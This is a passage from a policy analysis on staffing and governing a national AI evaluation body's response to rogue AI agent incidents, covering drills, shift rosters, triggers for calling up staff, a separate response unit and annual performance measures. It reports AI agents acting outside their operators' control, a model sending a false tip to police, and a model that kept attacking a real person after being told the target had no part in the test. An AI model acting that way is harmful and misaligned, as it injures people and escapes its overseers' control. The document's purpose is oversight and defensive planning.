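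The body would run each drill about every three months, the interval suggested earlier for mental tasks. It would need new scenarios each time, and developers could supply some. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a method for tracing how a system's controls could fail and lead to harm, and suggests that companies share the resulting scenarios with governments for exercises.

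Evaluators will probably use AI to search the logs, since no team could read tens of thousands of messages in a day. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US practices advise people to verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family than the one under investigation. They also advise investigators to look for similar agents that may have been involved. A drill should test whether evaluators do this, and its organisers could hide a second misbehaving agent in the logs and mention only the first.

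The US practices suggest checking a fix by replaying the events that led to the incident. The UK institute did something similar after the incident in its own laboratory. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the institute's staff gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far and let it continue. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. If a developer had proposed such a warning as the fix, this retest would have shown that it did not reduce the attacks. An ordinary safeguard test, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, might have missed the problem because nobody had requested the attack.

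Monitoring has the widest gap. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, lists some of the delays in 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach there. The author sells security services, but the figures come from the developers' own disclosures. To shorten these delays, an evaluation body needs a place for victims to report strange activity and someone on duty who recognises what they describe, rather than more model tests.

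### How many people to keep free

Suppose the body divides its staff as follows, and that one person in ten is away in a typical week.

| Group | Staff | Available | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core | 10 | 9 | Small-incident investigations, drills and the staff register |
| Launch testers | 40 | 36 | Pre-deployment tests and safeguard retests |
| Monitors | 10 | 9 | Post-deployment monitoring and trend reports |
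| Researchers | 40 | 36 | New tests and longer studies |

The core accounts for 10 percent of staff time and never works on launches. Research takes another 40 percent, and most of it can stop within a day. If each launch occupies 15 people for three weeks, 20 launches a year use about half of the launch testers' time. The testers spend the rest on retests and on preparing tasks for the next model.

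A serious incident needs people around the clock, at least at first:

| Task | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | 4 | 2 |
| Reconstructing the incident | 4 | 2 |
| Checking the fix | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring spread | 2 | 2 |
| Briefing and coordination | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 7 |

That makes 21 shifts a day, or 147 a week. If each person works five shifts a week, the body needs 30 people.

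The core starts alone, with six people by day and three by night. They ask the developer for the model and its logs, run the tests they already have, and call in 21 researchers for the next morning. Outside working hours, two members of the core are on call, so each member is on call one week in five. Staff join the core for six months at a time, so 20 people serve each year and everyone serves about once every five years.

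After two weeks, tired people start to make mistakes. The core and the researchers, 45 people in all, then split into three teams of 15. Two teams work on the emergency while the third spends a week on its ordinary jobs. The body can keep this up for some time, but research falls to a third of its normal level. Twelve weeks of this rotation would reduce the year's research by about 15 percent.

The plan lets researchers work on an emergency for at most twelve weeks, because they also write the tests for the next generation of models. If they stopped writing tests for half a year, the institute might be left with tests that every new model passes easily. At twelve weeks, the director has to bring in staff from elsewhere or hand the remaining emergency work to another agency.

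The limit makes sense only if emergencies are rare. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. If the body had to call in its researchers three times a year, they would get little research done, and the body would do better to enlarge the core.

### Who orders the switch, and what stops

The core's duty officer can call in the researchers for three days without asking anyone. The director must approve anything longer. Any one of these events is enough:

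- A developer, victim or cyber security agency reports an agent acting outside its operator's systems, and the operator cannot show that it has stopped.
- There is credible evidence that someone has stolen a leading model's weights.
- A test suggests that a model already on the market has a dangerous ability its developer did not report.

These triggers are deliberately low. In the AI Kill Switch Act, one ground for ordering a shutdown is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. By then it would be far too late to start calling in testers. False alarms do little harm by comparison. If the duty officer calls in 21 researchers for the second and third days and then sends them back, the body loses 42 days of research work. Ten false alarms a year would take up less than 5 percent of its research time.

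Work stops in this order:

1. Long studies, papers and conference visits.
2. Trend reports and retests of older models.
3. Full tests of less worrying launches, which get a light automated test instead.
4. Full tests of the most capable new models.

Only a minister can order the last step, because an untested model could cause the next emergency. In Britain the decision might go to the AI Cabinet Committee. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the committee on 30 November 2026 and will chair it. A committee of ministers is well suited to weighing one danger against another, but it would be too slow to make the first decision.

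### Two launches and an incident at once

Suppose two companies release leading models in the same week, and an agent built on a third company's model breaks into the computer systems of several hospitals. Two full launch tests take 30 people in total, and the incident takes another 30. With 90 people at work, the body easily has enough staff by headcount, with six launch testers, nine monitors and 15 researchers left over.

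It runs out of specialists instead. Suppose that 20 of the 100 staff know enough about hacking and agents to test the model or reconstruct the incident, and 18 of them are at work. Each launch uses five, which leaves eight. The incident needs 12 specialist shifts a day, or 17 people over a week, so the body is nine short. The director can close the gap in steps:

| Step | Specialists free | Specialists needed | Shortage |
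|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with both full launch tests | 8 | 17 | 9 |
| Give the less worrying launch a light test, which needs one specialist | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Stop testing the hospital model at night | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Borrow two people from another agency | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Each step has a drawback. The lightly tested model may reach the public with an ability that nobody measured, so the body should give it a standard test as soon as specialists are free. Stopping the night tests delays the first firm answer to ministers. The other agency will probably be busy with the same hospitals, in which case the loan will not work. If the loan fails, the director has to choose between the second launch and the incident.

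A larger reserve of researchers would help only if more of them could do log analysis. Training six researchers to do it might be the cheapest way to improve the plan, since the body already pays their salaries. Even then, the plan could not handle a second incident of the same size.

### A separate unit for rogue agents

The plan so far assumes that evaluators also respond to emergencies, but Britain is setting up a separate body for that. The October 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit "to investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. In the same package, HM Treasury described the AI Security Institute's extra £120 million as money for testing, research and technical standards. If the £40 million covers three years and each post costs £200,000 a year with equipment, both of which are guesses,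 it would pay for about 67 people.

The best argument for a separate unit is independence. The UK institute's own test agents caused the incident in its laboratory, and a body should not be the only investigator of its own mistakes. A company that shares its models voluntarily may also be less open with testers who could later investigate it and recommend a shutdown. In US aviation, the board that investigates crashes is separate from the agency that certifies aircraft, partly to keep investigations independent.

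A separate unit would also not have to work around AI companies' launch schedules. Its staff could learn work that evaluators seldom do, such as helping victims, preserving evidence for a prosecution and getting a cloud company to cut off an AI agent at night.

The unit would probably have enough to do. Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar, and about half reached an outside party. At that rate, around 45 incidents a year would reach an outside party. Britain would handle only some of them, but near-misses and foreign cases would give the unit more practice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which also responds to incidents, handled more than 200 nationally significant ones in a year, more than double the number the year before, according to Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*.

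The case for leaving incident response with the evaluators is that they know the models, as the UK institute showed in April when it quickly compared Claude Mythos Preview with earlier models. Investigators brought in only after an incident would have to ask the institute for such comparisons or repeat its work. A separate response unit would also be vulnerable to budget cuts if developers improved their controls and incidents became rare, because a treasury would see a team with few cases, much as California saw its mobile hospitals.

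Whether a separate unit should take over the log work may depend on where it recruits. In the example above, the evaluation body was nine specialists short. Handing over the log work would mean it needed eight or nine fewer people, which would almost close the gap. But if the unit hired those people from the evaluation body, the country would be no better off and would have an extra handover to manage.

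A reasonable compromise is for the unit to lead investigations, deal with victims and issue the public report, while the evaluators test the model and check the fix. Unit staff could spend a quarter of their time on pre-deployment tests to keep up with new models. The evaluators' emergency core could shrink to perhaps five people, who would start the tests and work with the unit. The unit should also lead any investigation of the evaluators, using a team that includes nobody who worked on the test in question. Britain's institute, its cyber security centre and its digital ministry are already working on a joint approach to containing agents, so the government would need to say clearly whether the unit or one of those three bodies is in charge.

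### What a legislature could check each year

Existing criteria mostly measure whether arrangements exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether a country has an emergency plan that covers AI, has explicit arrangements between agencies, and, since 2024, has held an exercise with an AI scenario and handled a real incident. These criteria are a useful start, but a country could meet the exercise criterion with one meeting. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 experts gathered at a Microsoft office in Virginia in 2024 for a US government tabletop exercise. That exercise would satisfy the criterion in 2026 even if nobody had acted on what they learned.

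A legislature could ask for results instead. The targets here fit the hypothetical body.

| Measure | Target | What a poor result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an unannounced call-up to 30 people at work | 24 hours | Managers are holding on to their researchers |
| Share of drills in which the team judged an unfamiliar model correctly within 72 hours | Four in five | Tests depend too much on the developer's help |
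| Time each developer takes to supply an unfiltered model and sample logs on request | One day | Access agreements do not work outside a launch |
| Fewest specialists free in any week of the year | Eight | Launches are using up the margin |
| Share of the emergency roster who did their emergency task, for real or in a drill, in the past three months | 90 percent | People are on the list but out of practice |
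| Share of faults found in drills that the body fixed within six months | 80 percent | Exercises have become a formality |
| Median time from the start of an incident to the body hearing of it | Shorter every year | Victims and companies do not know whom to tell, or do not want to |

The body should report the worst week for specialists, not an annual average. It should also name any developer that misses the one-day target, because the delay may be the developer's fault. An outside auditor could choose the call-up dates and mark the drills, so that the body does not grade itself. A committee of legislators with security clearance can see any secret results in full.

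The last measure, median delay, will rise for a year or two if the body gets better at finding old incidents that everyone had missed, even though monitoring has improved. Legislators should therefore also ask for the number of incidents and the delay in cases that began during the past year.
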